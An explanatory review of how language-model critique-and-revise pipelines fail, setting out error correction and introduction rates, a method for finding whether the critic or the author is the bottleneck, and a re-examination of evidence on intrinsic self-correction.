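# Where errors originate in language-model critique-and-revise pipelines

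## How critique-and-revise pipelines work and where they can fail

A critique-and-revise pipeline is a procedure for improving a language model's first answer. A model drafts an answer, a model comments on the draft, and a model rewrites the draft using the comments. The last two steps can repeat. The procedure uses only prompts, so it needs no additional training. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) described an early version, and the pattern is now common in systems for hard mathematics. *Turing Agent* (2026), for example, describes several research agents that repeatedly generate, critique and revise proofs.

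The procedure can still produce a wrong answer in different ways. The critique may be poor, a good critique may have no effect on the revision, or the revision may introduce an error into a correct draft.

### The two roles

The author writes and revises the draft, and the critic judges it and comments on it. (Papers also call the author a solver, generator, executor or refiner, and the critic a reviewer, verifier or feedback model.) One model can do both jobs, as in Self-Refine, where a single model drafts, comments and rewrites. Other designs separate drafting from revision. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) compares the model that writes the draft to a patient, the critic to a doctor, and the model that repairs the text to a treatment. The mathematics agent Aletheia also has a separate generator, verifier and reviser, according to *Automated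 Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). In these designs, two components share the author's job, so a bad revision is not necessarily the fault of the component that wrote the draft.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a fuller example, built for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. One model writes a solution and makes a first attempt to improve it. Under a new prompt that forbids repairs, the same model then checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report. The report separates critical errors, which break the proof's logic, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may hold but the argument is incomplete. After an optional step that removes mistaken items from the report, the model revises its solution and the checking starts again. The pipeline accepts a solution only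 if it passes five verification runs.

Designs differ in two ways that affect what can go wrong. The first is whether they include a written critique. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-step protocol (answer, explicit critique, revised answer) for some tasks. For others, it uses a two-step protocol in which the model looks at its earlier answer again and produces a new one. The two-step protocol combines judging and revising in a single reply, so an observer has no separate critique to inspect. The second difference is whether the pipeline always revises. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), the pipeline revises a draft only after the critic rejects it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adopts three-step prompting in which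 the model answers the question again whatever its feedback was, so it writes a new answer even after approving the first.

### Where the feedback comes from

A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 29 rolls, leaving 48 − 29 = 19. Suppose a model's draft instead reads "4 × 12 = 46, and 46 − 29 = 17". Whether a critic can find the multiplication error depends partly on the information it has.

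Huang and colleagues introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a setup in which one model criticises and revises its own answer with no outside information about whether the answer is right. The model that wrote 46 must itself detect that 46 is wrong. The Olympiad pipeline also fits this definition, since it runs on one model without web search, code or any other tools. The new prompt changes the task but adds no evidence.

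A second model can take the critic's role instead. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this cross-model correction. Pan and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, class another model's comments as external feedback. The comments do come from outside the author, but the second model has no answer key either. It may multiply 4 by 12 correctly where the author did not, or make a mistake of its own.

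Tools provide another kind of evidence. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model sends a query to a search engine or a program to a code interpreter, then uses the result to write its critique. For software, the obvious tool is a set of tests, whose failures go back to the model that repairs the code. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, treats trained critic models, external knowledge and external tools as separate categories. A tool makes some mistakes much harder to miss, but a model usually still has to choose what to run and interpret the result. An interpreter that evaluates 4 × 12 − 29 prints 19 and exposes the error. But if the critic misreads the story and asks for 4 × 12 + 29, the interpreter correctly evaluates the wrong expression and prints 77.

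Oracle feedback relies on the known correct answer, so it is available in experiments but not in ordinary use. Kamoi and colleagues identify two ways it enters studies. Some studies use the answer key as a stop signal, ending the loop as soon as the answer is right. Others use it as the feedback itself, telling the author whether its answer matches the key. The stop signal changes the procedure a great deal, because a correct draft never goes back for revision and so can never be lost. Gou and colleagues report a variant of this sort separately, in which the system corrects only the answers already known to be wrong. Huang and colleagues observe that anyone who already has the answer has little reason to ask a model for it. Oracles are useful for diagnosing errors. If the author is told by an oracle that 17 is wrong and still cannot reach 19, the failure cannot be explained by the critic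 missing the error.

The form of the feedback matters as well as its source. Pan and colleagues distinguish numerical scores from comments in natural language. A score of 0 for the baker's draft doesn't identify any step as wrong, so it can't misplace the error, but the author has to find the error without help.

### One problem, every branch

The table follows the baker's problem through the pipeline, first from the wrong draft (17) and then from a correct one (19). It assumes one round of critique, after which the author always gets a chance to rewrite.

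| Draft | Critique | Author's revision | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (wrong) | "Every step is correct." | keeps the draft | 17 | Missed error |
| 17 (wrong) | "The subtraction is wrong: 46 − 29 = 27." | adopts 27 | 27 | Wrong diagnosis |
| 17 (wrong) | "4 × 12 is 48, not 46." | keeps the draft | 17 | Correct critique, no uptake |
| 17 (wrong) | "4 × 12 is 48, not 46." | writes 48 − 29 = 21 | 21 | Failed repair |
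| 17 (wrong) | "4 × 12 is 48, not 46." | writes 48 − 29 = 19 | 19 | Successful correction |
| 19 (right) | "Every step is correct." | keeps the draft | 19 | Nothing goes wrong |
| 19 (right) | "4 × 12 is 46, so 17 are left." | keeps the draft | 19 | False alarm, resisted |
| 19 (right) | "4 × 12 is 46, so 17 are left." | adopts 17 | 17 | False alarm, then false reversal |
| 19 (right) | "Every step is correct." | recalculates, writes 21 | 21 | Unprompted false reversal |

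When the draft is wrong, the author has already made one mistake, and the remaining question is which role failed to correct it. If the error was missed, that role is the critic. Huang and Yang run the critic several times before they accept a solution, which guards against missed errors because a later check may catch one that an earlier check did not.

A wrong diagnosis is harder to classify, because the critic correctly reports that the draft is wrong but gives a faulty explanation. The critic may blame a sound step, as in the table, or find the faulty step and offer a bad remedy ("4 × 12 is 44", which leads to 15). A critique can also be true but insufficient. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a project in which people write critiques of video captions, requires a critique to be accurate (it invents nothing), complete (it identifies every error) and constructive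 (it explains how to fix what is wrong). A critique that identified only one of two slips in a longer calculation would be accurate but incomplete. If the author then fixed only that slip, it would be a mistake to blame the author for the wrong total.

Uptake occurs when a correct critique changes the next version of the answer. Whether the change is any good is a later question. An author that still answers 17 after reading that 4 × 12 is 48 has not used the critique. An author that writes 48 − 29 = 21 has used it but made a subtraction error, which is a failed repair. Both answers give the baker a wrong count, but fixing the first requires attention to how the author treats criticism, and fixing the second requires attention to how well it calculates.

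When the draft is right, the critic can do harm by reporting an error that does not exist. If the author keeps 19 despite this false alarm, the final answer is still correct. If it adopts 17, the result is a false reversal, in which a wrong answer replaces a correct one. Both roles have then failed, since the critic gave bad advice and the author took it. Huang and Yang put a filter between the roles for this reason: an optional review of the bug report can delete a false item before the author acts on it. They also encourage the author to revise a passage when it disagrees with a criticism, as a researcher might rewrite a paragraph that a referee has misread. In a proof, this can clarify the argument without changing the conclusion. The author in the baker example has less room to revise, since any change to 19 makes the answer wrong.

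The author can spoil a correct answer even when the critic raises no false alarm. Suppose the critic approves the correct answer, 19, but the author must still produce a final version, recalculates, and writes 21. A pipeline that stops when the critic approves the draft, like Tanveer's, prevents this error. It also prevents lucky corrections, such as when the critic misses the error in a draft answer of 17 but the author happens to recalculate and gets 19.

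An author cannot avoid errors by always accepting or always refusing criticism. *ReCrit* (2026), a study of training models to respond to criticism of scientific answers, notes that changing an answer helps when the first solution was wrong and harms when it was right. The author has to respond without being told which case applies. A tendency to revise can correct the wrong draft of 17, but it can also lead the author to change the correct draft of 19 when the critic raises a false alarm.

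These categories are clear in arithmetic, where an answer is right or wrong, but less so in proofs, which can be sound in outline and deficient in detail. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an author–critic system for open mathematical problems. In one case, the critic rejected a solution at every stage, although human referees judged it correct up to minor revisions. Whether those rejections were false alarms depends on whether the standard is a correct argument or a finished one, so a study has to set that standard before counting false alarms.

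### The four outcomes and what they hide

A simpler record compares only the draft with the final answer. Stav and colleagues tabulate the four possible outcomes as C2C (correct to correct), C2W (correct to wrong), W2C (wrong to correct) and W2W (wrong to wrong). This record needs only an answer key, and it separates answers gained from answers lost, which a single accuracy figure combines. It does not identify which role failed.

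Wrong to wrong has the most possible causes of the four outcomes. The critic can miss the error or misdiagnose it, and the author can ignore a good critique or fail to make the repair. Checking whether the answer changed helps a little, because it separates 17-to-21 from 17-to-17. But a missed error and an ignored critique both go from 17 to 17, so the two answers alone can't show whether the critic found no fault or the author disregarded a good comment. Right to wrong likewise includes both false alarms that the author accepted and changes that it made unprompted.

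Both outcomes that look like successes, right to right and wrong to right, can include faulty critiques. In some right-to-right cases, the critic rejected a correct answer and the author returned it unchanged, so a poor critic can appear harmless when paired with an author that rarely changes its answers. Tanveer's classification of rejections lists these cases separately. An author can also get from wrong to right without help from the critique. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, suggests that some models correct errors "accidentally", by solving the problem again without recognising the mistake. If an author received the bad advice "46 − 29 = 27", started afresh and arrived at 19, the result would count as a correction even though the diagnosis was wrong.

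Some studies infer the critic's judgement from the author's behaviour. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) count an error as detected when the answer changes. They acknowledge that formatting, chance or recalculation may also change the answer. In the baker's problem, if the author ignored the critique, their rule would count the error as undetected even though the critic had named the faulty multiplication.

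Recording the critic's verdict separately removes much of this ambiguity. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classifies each review by three facts: whether the draft was right, whether the critic asked for a revision, and whether the next answer was right. This gives eight categories instead of four, and separates errors the critic missed from critiques the author ignored. But the paper counts any request for revision as useful if the draft was wrong, even if the critique contains an error such as "46 − 29 = 27". An author that rightly disregarded that critique would therefore look the same as one that ignored a correct critique, such as "4 × 12 is 48". Only reading the critiques can distinguish the two cases.

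The distinction matters to anyone who can improve only one role, whether with a stronger model, an added tool or training. A better critic doesn't help if the author ignores its critiques, and false alarms do more harm when the author is more compliant. The bottleneck is the role whose improvement, with the other held fixed, would raise final accuracy most. It need not be the role with the most recorded failures. Suppose the critic misses the baker's error every time. A critic that always finds it would not improve the final answer if the author then writes 48 − 29 = 21.

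## How to measure each failure and identify the bottleneck

The four outcomes of revision give two rates. These rates and the accuracy of the drafts determine the accuracy of the final answers. We can estimate which role is the bottleneck by splitting the rates between the author and the critic.

### Accuracy before and after revision

Let *a* be the share of drafts that are correct. The error correction rate (ECR) is the share of wrong drafts that are right after revision, and the error introduction rate (EIR) is the share of correct drafts that are wrong after revision. Correct final answers are either correct drafts that survived, *a*(1 − EIR), or wrong drafts that the revision fixed, (1 − *a*)ECR. So:

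accuracy after revision = *a*(1 − EIR) + (1 − *a*)ECR

Subtracting *a* leaves the change in accuracy, (1 − *a*)ECR − *a* × EIR. This is positive when:

ECR / EIR > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the odds that a draft is correct. It equals 1 when half the drafts are correct, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. Better drafts make revision harder to justify, because revision can break more correct answers and fix fewer wrong ones.

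Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, propose this inequality as a test of whether to run another round. They treat a self-correcting model as a system that moves between a correct and an incorrect state, and the two rates are the probabilities of moving in each direction. They tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one of yes-or-no questions. Only three models did not lose accuracy: o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. All three had error introduction rates below 0.5%.

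The inequality itself has no fixed ceiling on EIR. A ceiling near zero is what it implies for strong models on problems they mostly solve. If 95% of drafts are correct and revision fixes 10% of the wrong ones, the gain disappears once EIR reaches 0.53%. Liu and Meng also changed the rate directly. Under a prompt that puts verification first, GPT-4o-mini's EIR fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. (A 2% rate can cost at most 2 points in one round, so the larger loss presumably built up over several.)

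### Why fixing more errors can gain less

In their study of intrinsic self-correction, Stav and colleagues report the shares of all questions on which the answer changed from wrong to correct and from correct to wrong. Dividing the first by the share of drafts that were wrong, and the second by the share that were correct, gives the two rates. The table shows these rates for two models on the multiple-choice part of BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard), a benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks.

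| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 35% | 39% |
| Wrong to correct, share of all questions | 12.75% | 7% |
| Correct to wrong, share of all questions | 13.25% | 3.25% |
| ECR | 12.75 / 65 = 19.6% | 7 / 61 = 11.5% |
| EIR | 13.25 / 35 = 37.9% | 3.25 / 39 = 8.3% |
| ECR / EIR | 0.52 | 1.38 |
| Break-even ratio, *a* / (1 − *a*) | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy after revision | 34.5% | 42.75% |

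Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed a larger share of its errors than DeepSeek V3.1, yet its accuracy fell by half a point while DeepSeek's rose by 3.75 points. This happened because Claude made more than a third of its correct drafts wrong, compared with about a twelfth for DeepSeek. Stav and colleagues check significance with McNemar's test, which compares only the number of answers corrected with the number made wrong. DeepSeek's gain is significant, but Claude's loss is too small to distinguish from no change. The safe reading is that revision did not improve Claude's accuracy, although it changed whether 26% of its answers were correct.

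*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same arithmetic under other names. Its "confidence level" is 1 − EIR, the share of correct answers that stay correct, and its "critique score" is ECR. Accuracy after self-correction is the average of the two, weighted by *a* and 1 − *a* respectively. "Critique" is a loose name because the paper's standard prompt only asks the question again.

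With that prompt, Llama3-8B-Instruct fixed 44.9% of its errors on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and kept 91.7% of its correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. When the prompt told it to look for errors, it fixed 47.9% of them but kept only 77.7% of its correct answers. Those rates imply a final accuracy of about 69.1%, which is lower than the 71.0% it started with. A prompt that stressed confidence led it to fix fewer errors and keep more correct answers. Yang and colleagues found that prompts and worked examples rarely improved one rate without lowering the other.

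Whether revision helps also depends on starting accuracy. On the same problems, GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its correct answers, more than Llama did, but its accuracy still fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Its ratio of ECR to EIR was about 7.5, and a model that starts at 93.6% needs a ratio of nearly 15 to break even.

### What happens over repeated rounds

If both rates stayed the same in every round, accuracy would settle at the level where gains and losses cancel. At that level *p*, *p* × EIR = (1 − *p*) × ECR, which gives:

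*p* = ECR / (ECR + EIR)

The limit *p* does not depend on the starting accuracy. A round helps only while accuracy is below *p*, which is the break-even condition in another form. Claude Haiku 4.5 would settle at 34.1%, and was almost there after one round. DeepSeek V3.1 would settle at 57.9%, but more slowly. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to *p* by 1 − ECR − EIR, about 0.8 for DeepSeek, so five rounds would take it to 51.7%.

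Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive and test this limit in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They used the rates measured in a single round to predict accuracy over five rounds, and actual accuracy followed the prediction closely on a range of models and datasets. When they changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy still converged to the same value. With an oracle stop signal, EIR is zero, so in their theory accuracy converges to 100% whenever ECR is above zero, even if the model is only guessing.

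The prediction for DeepSeek should still be treated as rough, because it assumes that rates stay constant across rounds. Suppose a model always fixes half of its wrong answers on a second attempt and can never fix the other half. ECR would then fall from 50% in the first round to zero in the second, even though the model hasn't changed. Yang and colleagues can reasonably assume that the chances for a single question stay constant, because their model is given only its latest answer in each round. Constant rates for a whole dataset are a further assumption, which they checked only for intrinsic self-correction. A pipeline that shows the author every earlier draft and critique might behave differently.

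### Splitting the rates between the roles

ECR and EIR describe the pipeline as a whole. To assign failures to a role, an evaluator can split each rate into the steps from the first section:

ECR = detection × diagnosis × uptake × repair

EIR = false alarms × acceptance × harm + unprompted changes

| Rate | Out of | Share in which |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | wrong drafts | the critic reports an error |
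| Diagnosis | detected errors | the critique names the real fault and a sound remedy |
| Uptake | correct critiques | the author changes the draft in response |
| Repair | critiques that the author used | the new answer is right |
| False alarms | correct drafts | the critic reports an error |
| Acceptance | false alarms | the author changes the draft in response |
| Harm | false alarms that the author accepted | the new answer is wrong |
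| Unprompted changes | correct drafts | the answer becomes wrong although the author accepted no false alarm |

The detection, diagnosis and false-alarm rates measure the critic's performance, and the other rates measure the author's. The harm rate can be below 100% because an author may rewrite a sound step and still reach the right answer.

Diagnosis is the hardest of these to measure because someone has to read the critiques. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) make this easier in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* by isolating one ability at a time. An oracle first picks out the wrong solutions, so the model doesn't have to detect them. The model must then name its first faulty step, and three stronger models supply the reference answer.

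Studies that don't measure diagnosis separately get coarser failure rates. *Precise but Uncoupled*, by Yang and colleagues, divides wrong drafts that stay wrong into "neglect" (the author model submits the same answer) and "try but fail" (it submits a different wrong answer). The paper calculates neglect over all wrong drafts, so the rate includes missed errors as well as ignored critiques. Nilayam and colleagues measured how often a changed answer is wrong and found rates of 53% to 94% across 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method. A high rate could come from bad diagnosis or bad repair.

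The product also assumes that every correction passes through the critic. The accidental corrections that Li describes break this assumption. Claude 3 Haiku identified 15 of its 148 wrong solutions (10.1%) as wrong when asked whether they were correct, but fixed 43 (29.1%) when asked to check and correct them. Detection and correction were measured with separate prompts, so the model may have noticed more errors while correcting than it reported when judging. But a product that starts with a detection rate of 10.1% cannot yield a correction rate of 29.1%, so ECR needs an extra term for corrections that bypass the critic.

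### The bottleneck as a replacement test

An evaluator can use these rates to estimate what would happen if one role became perfect and the other stayed the same. A perfect critic detects every error, diagnoses it correctly and raises no false alarms. A perfect author uses every correct critique, completes every repair and ignores every false alarm. The first drafts stay the same in both cases, because an author that also drafted perfectly would need no critic.

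The two invented pipelines below each handle 100 tasks and start with 60 correct drafts. In both, the critic raises false alarms on 20% of correct drafts, the author accepts half of those alarms, and 90% of the accepted alarms make the answer wrong. There are no unprompted changes and no corrections by other routes.

| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Diagnosis | 0.8 | 0.6 |
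| Uptake | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Repair | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy as built | 64.0% | 61.5% |
| Accuracy with a perfect critic | 76.8% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy with a perfect author | 82.4% | 69.6% |

In pipeline A, ECR is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.235 and EIR is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. The pipeline fixes 9.4 of the 40 wrong drafts and spoils 5.4 of the 60 correct ones, so accuracy rises from 60% to 64.0%. With a perfect critic, the author would fix 42% of the 40 wrong drafts (0.6 × 0.7), adding 16.8 correct answers to the original 60. A perfect author would fix the 56% of wrong drafts whose errors the critic detects and diagnoses (0.7 × 0.8), adding 22.4, so the author is the bottleneck.

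Replacing either the critic or the author with a perfect one removes every false reversal, so which replacement helps more depends on how well each handles real errors. The critic's product is detection × diagnosis, the author's is uptake × repair, and whichever has the smaller product is the bottleneck. In pipeline B, the critic's product is 0.24 and the author's is 0.72, so a perfect critic helps far more than a perfect author.

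Counting failures would wrongly identify the critic as the bottleneck in pipeline A. Of its 40 wrong drafts, 17.6 fail at the critic's steps (12 because it misses the error and 5.6 because it misdiagnoses it), and only 13 fail at the author's steps. But the author's steps were never tested on those 17.6 drafts, and the author would have failed on more than half of them.

The test is also a poor guide to small improvements. In pipeline A, raising uptake from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 1.6 points, raising detection from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 1.3, and reducing false alarms from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 2.7. A team that could make only one of these changes should reduce the critic's false alarms, even though replacing the author entirely would achieve more.

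The gains from the two replacements also aren't additive. In pipeline A, a perfect critic adds 12.8 points and a perfect author adds 18.4, but the two together add 36. *A Game-Theoretic Evaluation Benchmark for Modular Attribution in LLM Agents* (2025) handles such interactions with the Shapley value, which averages a component's contribution over every order in which the components could be improved. In pipeline A, the Shapley value is 15.2 points for the critic and 20.8 for the author. These values divide the joint gain fairly, but someone who can replace only one role still needs the separate gains.

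### When the other role's rates move

The main assumption behind these estimates is that replacing one role leaves the other's rates unchanged. In a single round, this is fairly safe when the author is replaced, because the critic judges the same drafts before the new author acts. It is much less safe when the critic is replaced. Pipeline A's author repairs 70% of the errors it works on, but those are only errors the current critic can find and explain. The errors the critic misses may also be harder to repair, in which case 76.8% is too optimistic. Better explanations could have the opposite effect by making the author more willing to act. Over several rounds, either role can affect the other, because the critic reviews each new draft.

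Tanveer's experiment kept the same author and changed the critic. When the author's own model was the critic, the author changed 32 of the 41 wrong drafts that the critic rejected, and 9 of the new answers (28%) were right. With a critic from another model family, it changed 24 of 27, and 12 (50%) were right. The numbers are too small to establish a real difference, and the two critics rejected different sets of drafts. Still, the results give no reason to treat the repair rate as a fixed property of the author.

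Running the replacement avoids some of this guesswork. *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) did this for image generation, where a critic model inspects a picture and writes an instruction, and a separate editing model carries it out, filling the author's revising role. The study replaced the critic's instructions with correct ones, written from a benchmark's record of what was wrong with each picture, and kept the pictures and the editor the same. Of 1,324 faulty pictures from one generator, the editor repaired 226 (17.1%) with the critic's instructions and 512 (38.7%) with the correct ones.

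The experiment did not include a perfect editor, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how one would perform. The ordinary critic named the right fault and the right object in 39.4% of the faulty pictures, so an editor that carried out every correct instruction would repair about that share. The actual editor repaired 38.7% of the pictures when given the correct instruction, so the critic and the editor were nearly equal bottlenecks. Multiplying the two rates predicts that the pipeline as built would repair 15% of the pictures, and it repaired 17%. Some of those repairs probably did not depend much on the critic's diagnosis, because 56 of the 226 repaired pictures were ones that the editor failed to repair when it had the correct instruction.

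### Why the test needs a control without critique

Samanta and colleagues note that apparent self-correction often reflects resampling, in which a second attempt succeeds without help from the critique. A control in which the author answers again without a critique can measure this effect. Suppose the author in pipeline A corrected 20% of its wrong drafts in this control. Since its ECR with the critique is 23.5%, the critique would account for only 1.4 of the 9.4 corrections per 100 tasks. The control must also include correct drafts, to count how many a second attempt spoils, because a critic might help mainly by leaving correct drafts alone.

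Agarwal and colleagues included such a control. Generating a new picture from the same request with a different random seed repaired 16% of a sample of faulty pictures, while the correct instructions repaired 37%, so most of the benefit came from the instructions. The exception was pictures with the wrong number of objects, where starting again repaired 15 of 58 and the correct instructions repaired 13. Because the correct instructions are what a perfect critic would give, this result points to the editor as the bottleneck for that kind of error.

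The control matters even more when the second model is stronger than the first. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) studied pipelines in which one model drafts an answer and another reviews the draft and writes the final answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini Flash Lite's drafts were 61.6% correct and GPT-5-mini's revisions were 79.3% correct. But GPT-5-mini scored 76.3% when given only the question. Nearly 15 of the roughly 18 points gained therefore came from giving the question to the stronger model.

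Comparing revision with asking the bare question again isn't always fair, because a review prompt also changes the form of the task. Ning and colleagues therefore also tested the same review prompt with a meaningless placeholder instead of the draft. This made little difference on the science questions. On programming problems, the strong models did far better when asked to improve an empty program than when asked to write one from scratch, by 25.9 points in one pair of models and 42.9 in the other. They also did better with the empty program than with the weaker model's real draft. Comparing revision only with plain re-asking would have made a benefit of the format look like a benefit of the draft.

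The same approach can test the critique itself. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, gave small programming models either information about errors in failed programs or a placebo with the same layout and no relevant content. Each condition allowed four attempts at each of 40 hard cases. The models produced a program that passed the visible tests in 10 cases with the real information and 12 with the placebo. İşcan does not conclude that the two are equivalent, and larger models may use such information better. But without the placebo, the 10 successes would have looked like evidence that the models had learned from the errors.

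In a replacement test, the control has to match the role that changes. A stronger author should also be tested without a critique, since it may answer more accurately than the old author even without one. A stronger critic may write out a full solution for the author to copy, so the result should be compared with the critic's accuracy when it answers the question alone. In Ning and colleagues' other pair of models, GPT-4o-mini scored 33.3% on the science questions. Gemini Flash scored 87.4% when it revised GPT-4o-mini's drafts and 89.9% when it answered without them.

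## Why models often fail to correct their own reasoning

In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested intrinsic self-correction on reasoning questions and found that accuracy fell in most cases. Later papers, including one by Stav and colleagues, cite this result as evidence that models cannot reliably judge their own answers, which would make the critic the weak role. But Huang and colleagues measured only the pipeline as a whole, and later studies have found tasks on which the same kind of review helps.

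### The 2023 experiment

Each question went through three prompts. The first asked for an answer. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the second was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The third told the model to improve its answer based on the problems it had found. A second round repeated the last two prompts.

GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge. The other models answered 200 sampled questions from each. The last column of the table shows accuracy (%) when Huang and colleagues used the answer key to end the loop as soon as an answer was right.

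| Model and benchmark | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 | Stopping by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

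GPT-4 lost a net 13 of 200 GSM8K problems over two rounds of self-correction. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell much further on CommonSenseQA, where at least half of its correct answers became wrong in the first round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems can push it towards one of them. One question asks what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword would result in. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "puncture wound", then objected that fencing swords are usually blunt and switched to "competition".

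Asking a model to find problems in its answer implies that there are some, so GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 got a neutral prompt saying that the answer could be correct or incorrect. They still lost accuracy. Two other wordings did not improve accuracy on either benchmark, but the size of the loss depended on the wording. When the prompt only asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its GSM8K score fell by half a point, or one problem in 200. The evidence that review failed to help is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it did serious harm.

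### Three faults in the earlier evidence

Earlier studies had reported that self-correction improved reasoning, and Huang and colleagues traced those gains to three faults in how the studies measured them.

Some studies used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, as in the last column of the table. This can make even guessing look like correction. With the key, GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its wrong answers on CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options. But a model that guessed at random among the options it had not yet chosen would correct 50% with two more tries.

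Other studies did not compare their method with an alternative that used as much compute. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Huang and colleagues ran three copies of GPT-3.5 for two rounds on GSM8K and compared them with self-consistency, which samples independent answers and takes the most common one. Debate used nine responses per problem and scored 83.0%, while self-consistency with nine responses scored 88.2%. Self-consistency with only three responses scored 82.5%, so letting the copies read one another's answers added at most about 0.5 percentage points.

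The third fault was a weak first prompt. In one task from Self-Refine, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly state that it must use all of them. The feedback step had the model identify missing concepts, so the critique supplied an instruction that belonged in the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues reran this version, self-correction raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8%, and self-correction reduced that to 75.1%.

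### Was the critic at fault?

Huang and colleagues conclude that the fundamental problem is that models cannot properly judge whether their reasoning is correct. This conclusion is about the critic, but in their experiment the same model critiqued and revised the answers, and they did not score the critiques separately from the final answers.

A fall in accuracy does not by itself show that the critic misses errors. On GSM8K, GPT-4 began with 191 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, and it had 183 correct answers after one round. It could have reached 183 by fixing all 9 wrong answers and making 17 correct ones wrong. Accuracy falls whenever revision ruins more correct answers than it fixes wrong ones, so a model that starts at 95.5% can lose accuracy even with a critic that catches every real error.

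The loss must come from correct answers that the model abandoned, either after the review wrongly flagged an error or after it found none. The third prompt encouraged changes in the second case, since it called for an improved answer regardless of the review's result.

The published transcripts suggest that the errors start in the review step. In one, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When it reviewed this answer, it reported a mistake that wasn't there and gave a new total of $37.50, which it repeated in the revision. The switch from "puncture wound" to "competition" also happened during the review. In a third transcript, the model found no problem in its review and kept its correct answer, so the third prompt did not always force a change. These are only a few examples, and the paper does not report how many reversals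 began in the review.

Li scored detection separately, on models' wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 identified 137 of its 168 wrong solutions (81.5%) as wrong but corrected only 45 (26.8%) when it had to find and fix the errors without hints. Because the detection test contained only wrong solutions, a critic that labeled every solution wrong would have scored 100%. The high detection rate is therefore compatible with the false alarms in the transcripts, and it does not establish that the failure lies in revision rather than critique. Having a model find the mistake in a given solution tests the critic more directly.

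### Errors that models fix in someone else's text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it does not use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the end of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. If the model corrects the error only when it is in the user's message, lack of knowledge cannot explain why it fails to correct the error in its own reply.

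Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

The benchmark's errors ranged from trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to mistakes in multi-step solutions. Fourteen open models without special reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%, meaning they reached the right answer about a third as often when the error was in their own text as when it appeared elsewhere. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the test cannot measure how often the same word would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

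The gap matters much less for errors that models make naturally. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they had the knowledge to fix at least that many. Changing the apparent source did not help with the rest, which the models may have lacked the knowledge to fix. Planted errors are easier to recognise because they are often errors the model would not have made.

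Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, also planted errors, but tested only whether models recovered within a single answer. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then introduced an error into that text, for example by changing an overtime rate from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal pay, and the first model finished the solution without being asked to check anything.

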